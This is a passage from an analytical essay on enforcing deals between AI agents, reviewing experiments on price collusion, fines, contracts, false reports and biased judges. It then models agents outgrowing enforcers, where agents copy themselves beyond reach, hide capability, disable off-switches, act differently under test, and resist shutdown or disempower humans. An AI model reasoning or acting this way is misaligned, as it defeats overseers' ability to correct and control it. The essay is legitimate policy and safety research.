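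Tran and Yu treat a cartel as enforced if an agent that cuts its price ends up worse off and its rival responds more strongly than it would under ordinary competition. The response has to be stronger because even a firm that cares only about current profit matches roughly a third of a rival's price cut. As a check, they tested simple trial-and-error learning programs that earlier work had found to punish price cuts. These programs answered a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money.

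The main experiments trained small language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding higher profits. A model trained against copies of itself learned to set prices a fixed amount above its costs, without responding to its rival. This left prices near the competitive level.

Two other training methods produced high prices. One group of models trained against a rival that always copied their last price. They learned not to cut prices, but because their rival never cut first, they didn't learn to respond to a cut. Another group trained against a rival that often undercut them, and they learned to match its cuts. Tran and Yu then paired models from each group with copies of themselves.

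| Trained against | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10 per cent cut | Effect on the agent that cut its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copies prices | 1.50 times | None | Gained 0.39 |
| A rival that undercuts | 1.49 times | Matched in full | Lost 0.18 |

The last column is in units of one period's competitive profit, and the second row comes from one successful training run. The two pairs charged almost identical prices, but only the second pair enforced them. Even this enforcement was weak, as it appeared in only four of nine training runs and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

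Tran and Yu also tested nine language-model pricing agents that had instructions but no special training. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. What the models wrote did not reliably predict what they did, as some of the others mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never retaliated.

Customers pay the same prices to both pairs in the table, so an enforcer has reason to act against both. Different remedies are likely to work on each pair, though, and the enforcer can't choose between them by looking only at prices. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee to guarantee the revenue of the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others then retaliate. This could break up the pair that matches cuts, but it would do nothing to the other pair, where an agent could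 already gain by cutting its price and doesn't. For that pair, the enforcer would do better to have the developer retrain the agents, or to bring in a competitor, which could undercut them without a response. A new competitor would gain much less against the pair that matches cuts, so there the enforcer might instead delay the information each agent gets about the other's prices.

The two kinds of remedy partly overlap. GPT-5.2 followed a written plan to match price cuts, but when Tran and Yu told it to maximise only its current profit, it responded to cuts about as much as an ordinary competitor would. A developer could therefore remove this kind of punishment by changing one sentence of the agent's instructions, though the company using the agent could change it back.

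These results come from simplified markets, mostly small models and few training runs, and they don't show that deployed agents can't collude. The test also requires a copy of the agent and its market. A developer can usually make one, but a competition authority would need the developer's help or a legal right to demand it.

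## Experiments with language-model agents under sanctions and enforced contracts

The pricing agents in Tran and Yu's experiments faced no outside authority. Other researchers have put language-model agents under an authority that can fine or ban them, or have given them contracts that software enforces. The earlier arguments assumed that an agent will change its conduct because it expects a penalty. Most of these experiments test that assumption only indirectly, because many of the agents had already been penalized, or had seen others penalized, before the researchers measured their behavior.

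### A written ban and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a ban with a system of penalties in a simulated Cournot market. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products and decided every round how much of each to produce. Earlier work had found that language models in this position tend to divide the market even though the firms can't talk to each other, so that each firm sells nearly all of one product and faces little competition.

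The firms played under three regimes. In the first, they had no rule. In the second, their instructions included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. In the third, a program checked the market for signs of division and applied a fixed scale of penalties. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. It could recover its standing by making both products again.

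Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded every run on a scale from 0 (no more division than under ordinary competition) to 4 (severe division).

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44% | 6% |
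| Runs with mild division at most | 11% | 11% | 48% |

The penalties reduced division in all six pairings, while the ban made no reliable difference. The ban seemed to help when Grok-4 Fast played itself, with the average grade falling from 3.20 to 2.40, but the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

The ban contained a vague threat, telling the firms that these practices were "subject to regulatory scrutiny" and that somebody might be monitoring their decisions. No scrutiny followed, so the experiment compares an unenforced threat with one that a program carried out.

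Besides its penalties, the enforced regime also differed from the ban by sending each firm a new notice of its standing every round. The sample notices include advice to make both products, and some of the improvement may have come from repeating this advice. Testing a fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would show how much. The program also penalised roughly the same features of the market that the researchers used for grading, so the firms may have learned to satisfy the measures without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds like these.

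### Contracts that software enforces

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of agents that do better if they can rely on each other's promises. Each agent crosses a board of coloured squares and pays a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One agent starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that doesn't gets nothing. In the main version of the game, the agents can't swap chips, but each can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves.

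Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without a contract, nothing forced an agent to keep its promise, and on average 32 per cent of promised payments failed. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. An agent might have failed to pay because it had run out of chips, so not all of these failures were betrayals.

In the contract version, the agents had up to eight turns to negotiate which squares each would pay for. A separate model turned their deal into code, both agents had to accept the code, and the game made the payments automatically. An agent that couldn't pay scored zero. The agents' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum under these contracts. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

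The negotiation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In another version, the agents negotiated in the same way but left their deal in ordinary language, and a judge model decided at each move whether the deal covered it. Both agents then reached the goal on only 46 per cent of those boards, a worse result than with no contract. The agents had agreed to pay for about as many squares as under the coded contracts, roughly 1.3 of the two each needed, but they made fewer further deals to cover the rest. When they rejected a further deal, they cited the contract as the reason 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under coded contracts. An enforced but incomplete agreement can apparently leave agents worse off if they treat it as complete.

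On half the boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other couldn't. Without a deal, the stronger agent could score 70 and the weaker one nothing, while together they could score a combined 140. As in the base case, some deals would have left both better off than acting alone. Without contracts, no model found such a deal on any of these boards. Both agents often reached the goal, which means the stronger one had helped the weaker without getting anything in return. Coded contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68 per cent on average and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's.

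In the bargaining model, by contrast, A demands at least its conflict payoff and tries to get more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the language models may not have noticed the profitable options a contract could create, and so settled for balanced agreements. A principal whose agent held the stronger position might reasonably want an agent that negotiates better.

Five of the six models played each board only once under each kind of contract, and none played against a different model. The coded contracts were always enforced. Wyse and colleagues suggest that future work vary the enforcement and the penalties for breaking a promise.

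### Whether agents choose to be governed

The agents in Wyse and colleagues' game could refuse a contract, but they accepted one 86 per cent of the time. Haiku 4.5, the model that almost always kept its promises, accepted only 67 per cent of the time. It may have had less need of enforcement, though one model is not much evidence.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a more direct choice in a public-goods game, which tests whether people will contribute to something that benefits everyone. Seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group. If all seven are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. Together they earn the most if everyone contributes everything, but any one agent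 earns more by contributing nothing while the others contribute.

Before contributing, each agent chooses one of two groups. In the first, nobody can reward or punish anyone. In the second, a member can spend one token to take three from another member or give another member one. The game lasts 15 rounds. The table compares the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

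| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
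| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and three of the five chose the group with sanctions less than half the time. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini played only one game each, so the results may not hold for newer reasoning models.

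(The paper describes an extra 20 tokens a round for members of the group with sanctions, which would have been a good reason to join whatever an agent made of the sanctions. But o1-mini's average payoff is too high for that, so everyone probably received the tokens.)

Agents that chose the group with sanctions did not always contribute much. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini chose it every time but contributed little more than half its tokens. The other models contributed a lot, but this does not show that sanctions were the cause, since agents inclined to contribute may also be the ones inclined to join. GPT-4o agents almost always joined but punished hardly anyone. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment punished more often than they rewarded.

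Other results also suggest that agents are poor at punishing each other. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round when group members could punish each other, while language models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. The models tended to punish those who contributed more, although one with 32 billion parameters mostly punished those who contributed less. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, when the model chose the size of punishments, agents that neither contributed nor punished took over the population by the second round, possibly because the punishments were too small to matter.

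This is a reason for the port not to leave enforcement to the booking agents. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, a program imposed the penalties that worked, using a fixed scale, and the firms had no say in whether to apply them.

### False reports and biased judges

An outside enforcer may still depend on agents for information. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other in three simulated settings: marketing agents compete for the votes of simulated social-media users, chatbots compete for users' preference, and fishing agents share a lake that they can exhaust. Each setting has rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and an agent that the system removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

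Half the agents in each run were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt had trained some of them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They told these agents to follow the rules, but the agents broke the rules much more often than similar models trained on good advice and secure code. Others had instructions to win at all costs, and some of those also had hints or direct orders to misuse the reports.

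At first, any report got the accused agent removed immediately. Under this rule, the agents trained on bad advice and code filed many false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings, although nobody had trained or told them to. Honest agents were removed almost as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketing agent gains by removing any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most by removing agents that overfish.

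This is the danger in the earlier example, where B could freeze A's bookings by filing a baseless complaint. Ye and Steinhardt tried four remedies. They scored each rule by comparing how fast it removes rule-breakers with how fast it removes honest agents. A rule that removed agents at random would score 1. The first three columns are for agents trained on bad advice and code, and the last shows the worst result across all three settings and four kinds of bad actor.

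| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove anyone whose report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weigh reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

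Removing agents whose reports failed the check was the best rule in several settings where the bad actors had orders to abuse the system, but it did worse than chance among the chatbots in the table. Honest agents and the small model that checked reports both sometimes made mistakes, and one rejected report was enough for removal. The bond required of complainants in the earlier example has a milder form of the same weakness, because its value depends on how well the port can tell baseless complaints from honest ones.

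The last two rules use a reporter's record to decide how much attention its reports deserve. If an agent has made *v* reports that passed the check and *f* that failed, its reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. The system adds up the reputations of the agents that report a target and checks the target only when the total reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough. An agent with 10 good reports and 10 false ones has a reputation of 12/23, or 0.52, and reports from two such agents still trigger a check. An agent can therefore keep some influence by mixing true reports with false ones.

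To stop this, the last rule makes each false report count for more than the one before. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the 10 false reports together count as 165, and the agent's reputation falls to 12/178, or 0.07. It would take 10 reports from agents like this to trigger a check. This rule ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 cases. It never removes an agent just for filing a false report, so an agent that makes an honest mistake loses only some influence.

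These results show which agents each rule removes, but not whether the prospect of removal made any agent behave better, because the main experiments had no comparison in which agents could break the rules without risking removal. Bad actors may also make up far less than half of the agents in real systems.

A biased judge is harder to correct, because the fault lies in the body that would check the reports. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a town with one company and three workers. The company tries to maximise its profit and can cut wages, lengthen hours or spend less on safety. The workers can negotiate, sue, strike or damage property. Language models play the company, the workers, the courts and the legislature. Each party acts twice a month for four simulated months, and Wang and colleagues ran each version six times.

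In the biased version, any ruling or new law that favoured the workers had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed. The workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run, down from 7.0 in the unbiased version, while the company filed 4.3, up from 0.8. Workers who could no longer get a fair ruling turned to protest and sabotage, and the legislature then passed laws against them.

The settlement model predicts the fall in workers' lawsuits. In the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance of winning, an award of 100 and costs of 10, a trial was worth 50 to A. If a judge reversed 70 per cent of A's victories, a trial would be worth only 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 8, and B would have little reason to settle. The company's new eagerness to sue also fits the model, since the company now had a good chance of winning even weak cases.

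Wang and colleagues also measured the workers' welfare with a score combining pay, hours and safety. The score averaged 58.8 without any law and 67.5 with a legal system that developed during the simulation. When the town began with basic labour laws, it was 74.7, or 69.6 if workers had to pay a fee and take time off work to sue. The standard deviations were large, at 7 to 12. If they measure variation between runs, six runs are too few to rule out chance for either comparison. The increase in the company's lawsuits is much clearer.

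In the version that began without laws, the workers sued at first, but the company ignored them because no law supported their claims. Suing became useful only after the legislature started to pass laws in the second month. Like the written ban in the market, the right to complain had little effect until complaints could lead to consequences.

### Penalties already seen and penalties only expected

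An agent that competes fairly after paying three fines has responded to experience. The prospect of intervention can prevent a dispute only if the agent responds before anyone has fined it. The experiments differ in how well they can show this earlier response.

| Experiment | Had the agents already seen penalties? | Comparison without penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Market with fines | Yes, in nearly all runs | Yes |
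| Reports and removal | Yes, after the first removals | No |
| Public goods | Yes, though punishments were rare | Only if the agents chose it |
| Town with courts | Yes, after the first rulings | Yes |
| Coded contracts | Not when they signed | Yes |
| One-off crimes | No | Yes |

In the market, 81 of the 90 runs with penalties included at least one warning or fine, and the first took effect around the fifth round on average. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. The other nine runs are weak evidence that firms behaved well because they anticipated penalties, since about as many runs without any rule (10 of 90) had no more than mild division. A better test would compare what the firms produced in the first few rounds, before the program acted. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recorded every round, so they could run this test without new experiments.

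The firms may also have had little basis for predicting penalties. In the sample notices, a firm under review learns only that penalties may follow, and a firm sees the rate only once it is already paying. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by its probability exceeds the extra profit from colluding. But they chose the size of the fines by trying several versions, and the main experiment didn't vary the size or the probability, so it can't show whether the agents weigh them in this way.

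The coded contracts give some evidence that the agents planned ahead. Each game was separate, so the agents had seen no enforcement when they signed, yet they then made 38 per cent fewer unenforced promises. They seem to have relied on the code because they expected it to work. But agents that expect a deal to hold may not also fear a fine.

Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test of a penalty that is only expected, separately from the simulated town. They gave a model 10,000 profiles of imaginary people, with details such as age, income and education. For each profile, the model chose what the person would do when faced with one temptation: to shoplift, to attack someone in a bar, or to have a paid sexual encounter. Some profiles included an impression of how severely the law punishes the offence, on a six-level scale from no consequences to extremely severe punishment.

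When the profile included no belief about punishment, Qwen2.5-72B chose shoplifting for about 1.2 per cent of the people from one developed country and assault for about 0.25 per cent. The rates rose sharply when the profile included the belief that people rarely get into trouble for the offence. They fell as the expected punishment became heavier, and from the fourth level, where serious consequences were likely, nobody committed any of the three crimes.

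So describing a likely punishment to a model can change its choices before it has been punished. But the model was predicting how a person would act, and it could predict that prison deters people without being deterred itself when it pursues its own goal. The six levels also seem to raise the chance of punishment along with its severity. The bargaining formulas treat these as separate quantities, and this test doesn't show which one the model responded to.

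Agents' explanations are a limited guide to how sanctions affect their behavior. In the public-goods game, o1-mini justified contributing nothing by pointing out that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, which suggests it would have acted differently under sanctions. However, what Tran and Yu's pricing agents wrote did not reliably predict what they did, and the same may be true of what agents write about penalties.

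### The missing experiment

Four searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment in which two agents bargain while researchers vary how likely a human is to intervene, how soon, or how forcefully. The searches were limited, so such an experiment may exist.

Several experiments include parts of what a test of how the prospect of intervention affects bargaining would need. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents play a repeated security dilemma, where each may attack because it fears the other will. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in conflict, and adding a third agent made war 16 percentage points more likely. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has agents bargain over supply contracts when one knows something the other doesn't, and varies who proposes first and how patient the agents are. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for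 Legal Research* (2025) includes a mediator, but compares the two sides' negotiating styles, not different powers for the mediator.

An experiment could use the version of the base case in which A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a fight would cost B 15 rather than 5. A makes one demand, which B accepts or rejects. If B rejects it, an intervener may arrive before the fight, give 40 to A and 60 to B, and impose a cost on each. The researchers would tell both agents the chance of intervention and its cost, and use new copies of the agents for every dispute so that no agent had seen an intervention before.

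The earlier formulas then predict what A should demand if it wants the highest average payoff.

| Chance of intervention | Intervention costs each agent 5 | Intervention costs each agent 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 (bold) | 75 (bold) |
| 15% | 70.5 (bold) | 74.25 (bold) |
| 50% | 60 (bold) | 67.5 (safe) |
| 85% | 48 (safe) | 69.25 (safe) |

The agents should fail to agree one time in five after a bold demand and never after a safe one. Agent A should switch from bold to safe demands when the chance of intervention passes 71 per cent if intervention costs 5, and 29 per cent if it costs 30. An agent that responds to the chance of intervention but not to its cost would behave the same way in both columns. An agent that makes safe demands whenever its instructions mention a fine would make them even in the first row.

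The experiment should therefore include a version that doesn't mention an intervener, as well as the version in which the chance of intervention is zero. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model chose crime more often when told that people rarely got into trouble than when told nothing.

In the first stage, a program could play B and accept exactly the demands that B should accept under the model. This would show how A responds to the intervener without B rejecting demands it finds unfair. A second stage would use language models for both A and B, because the question is whether they reach agreement.

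To test the effect of delayed intervention, researchers could let A take B's berths without asking. In the earlier example, where an intervener would recover half of A's gains, A benefited from acting first only if the response took more than 30 hours. They could replace hours with turns and compare delays of 15 and 60 turns. An agent that accounts for the delay should wait when it is 15 turns and seize the berths when it is 60. If the intervener would recover everything, the threshold would be 90 turns, so the agent should wait in both cases.

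Testing the effect of experience requires a separate stage, in which each agent goes through ten more disputes after being told, truthfully, that each has a 50 per cent chance of intervention. By luck, some agents will see seven or eight interventions and others only two or three. If the agents that saw more interventions become more cautious, even though all were told that the chance would stay the same, they are responding to what they have seen.

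An experiment could also keep the same numbers but describe the intervener as a court, a government, the agent's own developer or an automatic rule. The bargaining model predicts that the description would make no difference. If agents gave way more readily to a developer, their training would probably be the reason, and results from automatic penalties, such as those in the simulated market, would be a poor guide to how agents respond to people.

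About 200 disputes in each condition would be enough to detect a fall in failed bargains from 20 to 10 per cent fairly reliably. The table's eight cells would therefore need 1,600 disputes, which is affordable for most models. Using several models matters more than running one model more times, because repeated runs mostly show how that one model behaves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treated each of their six pairings as a single observation for this reason.

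A fine in such an experiment is only a number in the agent's instructions, and a model might respond to it less than to the loss of something it needs. Researchers could give the fine more consequence by deducting it from a budget that the agent must use in later disputes. They could also test whether the agent still makes the safe demand when its principal pays the fine.

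## What happens when agents outgrow the enforcer

The fines in the simulated market always took effect, because the program that imposed them also ran the market. Outside a simulation, an intervener can try to punish an agent and fail. The agent may have copied itself to computers the intervener can't reach, or its customers may depend on it so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Enforcement capacity is the probability that an attempted sanction takes effect, and it may fall as agents become more capable.

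Suppose A and B share a computing cluster worth 100 a year, and their deal gives 50 to each. A could break the deal and take another 30 from B, but the fine for doing so is 50. With an enforcement capacity of 0.9, A expects to pay 0.9 × 50 = 45, so it keeps the deal. A year later A runs on a better model, and enforcement capacity has fallen to 0.2. A now expects to pay 10, so it expects to gain 20 by breaking the deal. The deal can fail because the upgrade made A stronger against the enforcer, even if, unlike in the earlier dispute over a cluster, it made A no stronger against B.

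The fine is large enough as long as capacity is at least 30 / 50 = 0.6. At a capacity of 0.2, the fine would have to be 150, which A's principal may be unable to pay.

A may be able to benefit without breaking the deal. Once capacity has fallen, A would gain 20 from a breach and B would lose 30, so both do better if B gives A between 20 and 30 each year and A leaves the rest alone. As in Cetinyan's argument, the terms change without conflict. An outsider would see two agents peacefully revising a contract, although B had lost about half its share because nobody could protect it.

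### Whether the deal fails early

B can foresee that A will break the deal next year. If B keeps the deal until then, it gets 50 this year and 20 the next, or 70 in total. If B could instead attack now and secure 40 in each of the two years, it would get 80 minus the sanction it expects for attacking. B therefore attacks only if the expected sanction is below 10.

If B faces the same fine of 50 and capacity is still 0.9, the expected sanction is 45 and an attack leaves B with only 35. The enforcer that holds A to the deal now therefore also deters B from attacking because it fears what A will do later. The deal fails early only if B's attack is too fast to sanction reliably or too lightly punished. If B can lock A out within seconds and hide the evidence, so that a sanction has only a 15 per cent chance of success, B expects to lose 7.5 and attacks. B also attacks if capacity is 0.9 but the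 fine for a lockout is only 10, since it then expects to lose 9.

This result depends on the short time horizon. B would pay the fine for attacking only once, but if it kept the deal, it would lose part of its share every year after the enforcer weakened. The table extends the example to later years. B still gets 20 in each later year if it keeps the deal, and 40 a year if it attacks now.

| Years after the enforcer weakens | B keeps the deal | B attacks, before any sanction | Expected sanction needed to stop B |
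|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 120 | 30 |
| 3 | 110 | 160 | 50 |
| 6 | 170 | 280 | 110 |

With three such years, even today's expected sanction of 45 is too small to deter B's attack. A could still prevent it by giving B another 5 this year. But A can give up at most its own 50 this year, which together with the sanction closes a gap of up to 95. With six such years the gap is 110, so A can't give B enough now, and B has no reason to believe a promise to give more later.

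Powell's 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this mechanism for states. He found it behind preventive wars, wars that start because attacking first is an advantage, and wars over things that make their owner stronger. In each case, power will shift so much and so quickly that the declining side can't get enough today to make up for what it will lose later. Powell's states have no enforcer above them. When there is an enforcer, the shift can be its own decline, but until then its sanctions make attacking early less attractive.

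An intervener can do more to prevent an early attack by reversing it than by fining B. If the intervener also restores the original deal whenever it succeeds, B keeps what it seized only one time in ten. Attacking would then be worthwhile only if the enforcer were weak for at least 24 years, rather than three. This assumes the intervener can restore anything the attack destroys.

### Power shifts and the off-switch

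In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He expects power to shift quickly towards the AI systems because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some of their abilities have appeared suddenly as the models grew, and AI systems may help build better ones.

Sudden shifts worry him most. He cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon argued that rational parties may still be able to avoid war by bargaining if power shifts continuously. In the cluster example, suppose capacity falls by 0.1 a year. B has to pay A nothing until capacity drops below 0.6, and then 5, 10, 15 and finally 20 a year. B ends up with the same 30 a year as after a sudden fall, but it keeps a larger share for longer, and both agents have time to adjust. However, smooth progress in AI doesn't guarantee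 a smooth decline in enforcement. An agent that gets slightly better at finding security flaws each month may go from being unable to escape its developer's servers to being able to within a single month.

Goldstein writes about two sides, AI and humanity. In a dispute between two AI agents, A and B, the humans who might intervene are a third party, and their declining power gives them their own reason to act early. A government that expects to lose control of A next year may prefer to switch it off now, even if A has kept every agreement. If A expects this, it has reason to hide how capable it has become. B would gain from an early shutdown of A, so it has reason to exaggerate A's progress.

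An off-switch could keep capacity high, but Goldstein thinks agreement on one would be unusually difficult, because AI systems that accepted it would lose power and so be weaker in every later negotiation. He sees the same difficulty in any compromise on letting AI systems improve themselves. Agreement looks easier between A and B. An off-switch that kept capacity at 0.9 would save B up to 30 a year and cost A only the 20 it could gain from a breach, so B could pay A to accept one. A would ask for much more if the person holding the switch could use it for other purposes, and might refuse if that person were B's developer. A switch that worked only after a court had found a breach would be easier to agree on. Even then, A could take the payments and later learn to disable the switch.

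Goldstein's main remedy for power shifts is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and to rule out self-improving AI systems. In this example, the limit only has to keep the intervener's capacity above 0.6. He also wants better measurement of what AI systems can do, because he expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a conflict. They have never fought one, nobody can fully explain how the systems work, and some people assume that AI will always be docile. Measurement would help an intervener that wrongly believed its capacity was still 0.9. But if the intervener published a finding that its capacity had dropped to 0.4, A would learn that it could profit by breaking the deal.

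Once a conflict starts, its damage depends on whether the parties can limit it. Goldstein follows Thomas Schelling in arguing that this takes limits both sides recognise, such as not crossing a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems have too little in common to find such limits, since an AI system may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs.

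Two AI agents have more in common with each other than with people. They could agree to leave each other's backups alone, for example, because each has backups to lose. Such an agreement would give people little protection, though. Two agents that operate satellites might avoid damaging each other's control software but still fill an orbit with debris, because neither needs that orbit.

### Agents that nobody can disable

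Kolt warns that an agent that has become too capable to disable might also avoid obvious offences and commit ones that humans can't readily detect. If capacity stays at 0.9 but the intervener notices only half of A's breaches, A expects to lose 22.5, which is less than the 30 it gains. Testing may not reveal the problem in advance, because current models can often detect tests and may behave differently during them.

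An agent that nobody can switch off may still have something to lose. Suppose A would lose 50 if it were shut down, but an attempt has only a 10 per cent chance of success, while a bank could freeze 30 of A's money with a 90 per cent chance of success. A's expected loss from both sanctions is 5 + 27 = 32, which is enough to prevent the breach. A could move the money first, so the intervener would have to watch for large transfers.

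### Giving agents a stake in the legal order

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans would be safer if AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, whether or not the systems are conscious. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under current law, a company owns its AI system and has strong reason to retrain or replace it if it pursues other goals. A system that reasons strategically therefore has reason to resist.

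The model is a game between humans and AI. An attack by humans means shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI, and an attack by the AI means permanently disempowering humans. Each cell of the payoff table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

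Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers to illustrate this prisoner's dilemma and acknowledge that the situation might be structured differently.

They argue that threatening the AI with penalties won't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. The same problem arises in the cluster example, even with a strong enforcer. Suppose the sanction is a shutdown, which would be a loss of 50 for A, and A thinks its developer is 50 per cent likely to replace it soon anyway. Breaking the deal then adds only 0.5 × 45 = 22.5 to A's expected loss, which is too little to deter A. The threat works only if A puts the chance of replacement at no more than one in three. Developers routinely retire old models, so this could weaken sanctions long before any agent can defeat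 them.

A right not to be deleted could make an AI prefer obeying humans who exploit it to fighting them. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the right could raise the AI's payoff from obeying from 0 to 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting. The humans' payoff would fall from 5,000 to 3,500, which is still more than the 3,000 they get from leaving the AI alone. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If exploiting an obedient AI were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, they couldn't give the AI the 1,000 it needs and still keep more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later because it lowers their payoff, and the AI would expect that.

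A contract between the two sides not to attack each other also fails, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on small trades, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. In their example, each side gets 3 from a completed trade, and a court can enforce a contract of that size. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

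That calculation counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but discounting also limits the total value of trade. If each trade is worth 3 and has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, the whole series is worth only 3 / 0.01 = 300. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, that chance must be below 0.06 per cent, or below 6 per cent if each trade is worth 300. The outcome depends on how much the parties earn from trade compared with what one of them could seize.

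Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after the change, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should attack when it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. Rights therefore make peace possible but not certain. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law would also help by giving the two sides a shared expectation of peace.

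Trade can continue only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein compare a capable AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She pays a slower accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need those chips to live. But if it were short of energy, which people do need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve. An AI strong enough to win a conflict with humans without much risk falls outside the model. The argument therefore applies while enforcement is weakening, and gives less reason for confidence about what follows.

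The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as to conflict, and research showing less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded. Neither involved a party whose abilities could double in a year, as an AI agent's might.

Legal rights could also affect a deal between two agents, because an enforcer too weak to punish A can still refuse to help it. Suppose A has contracts worth 25 that only a court can protect. The court could declare that A will lose this protection if it breaks its deal with B, which would let A's customers keep what they owe it. With the expected fine of 10, A would lose 35 in total, more than it would gain from the breach. This could work even if the court can't overpower A, as long as it can enforce the contracts against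 A's customers.

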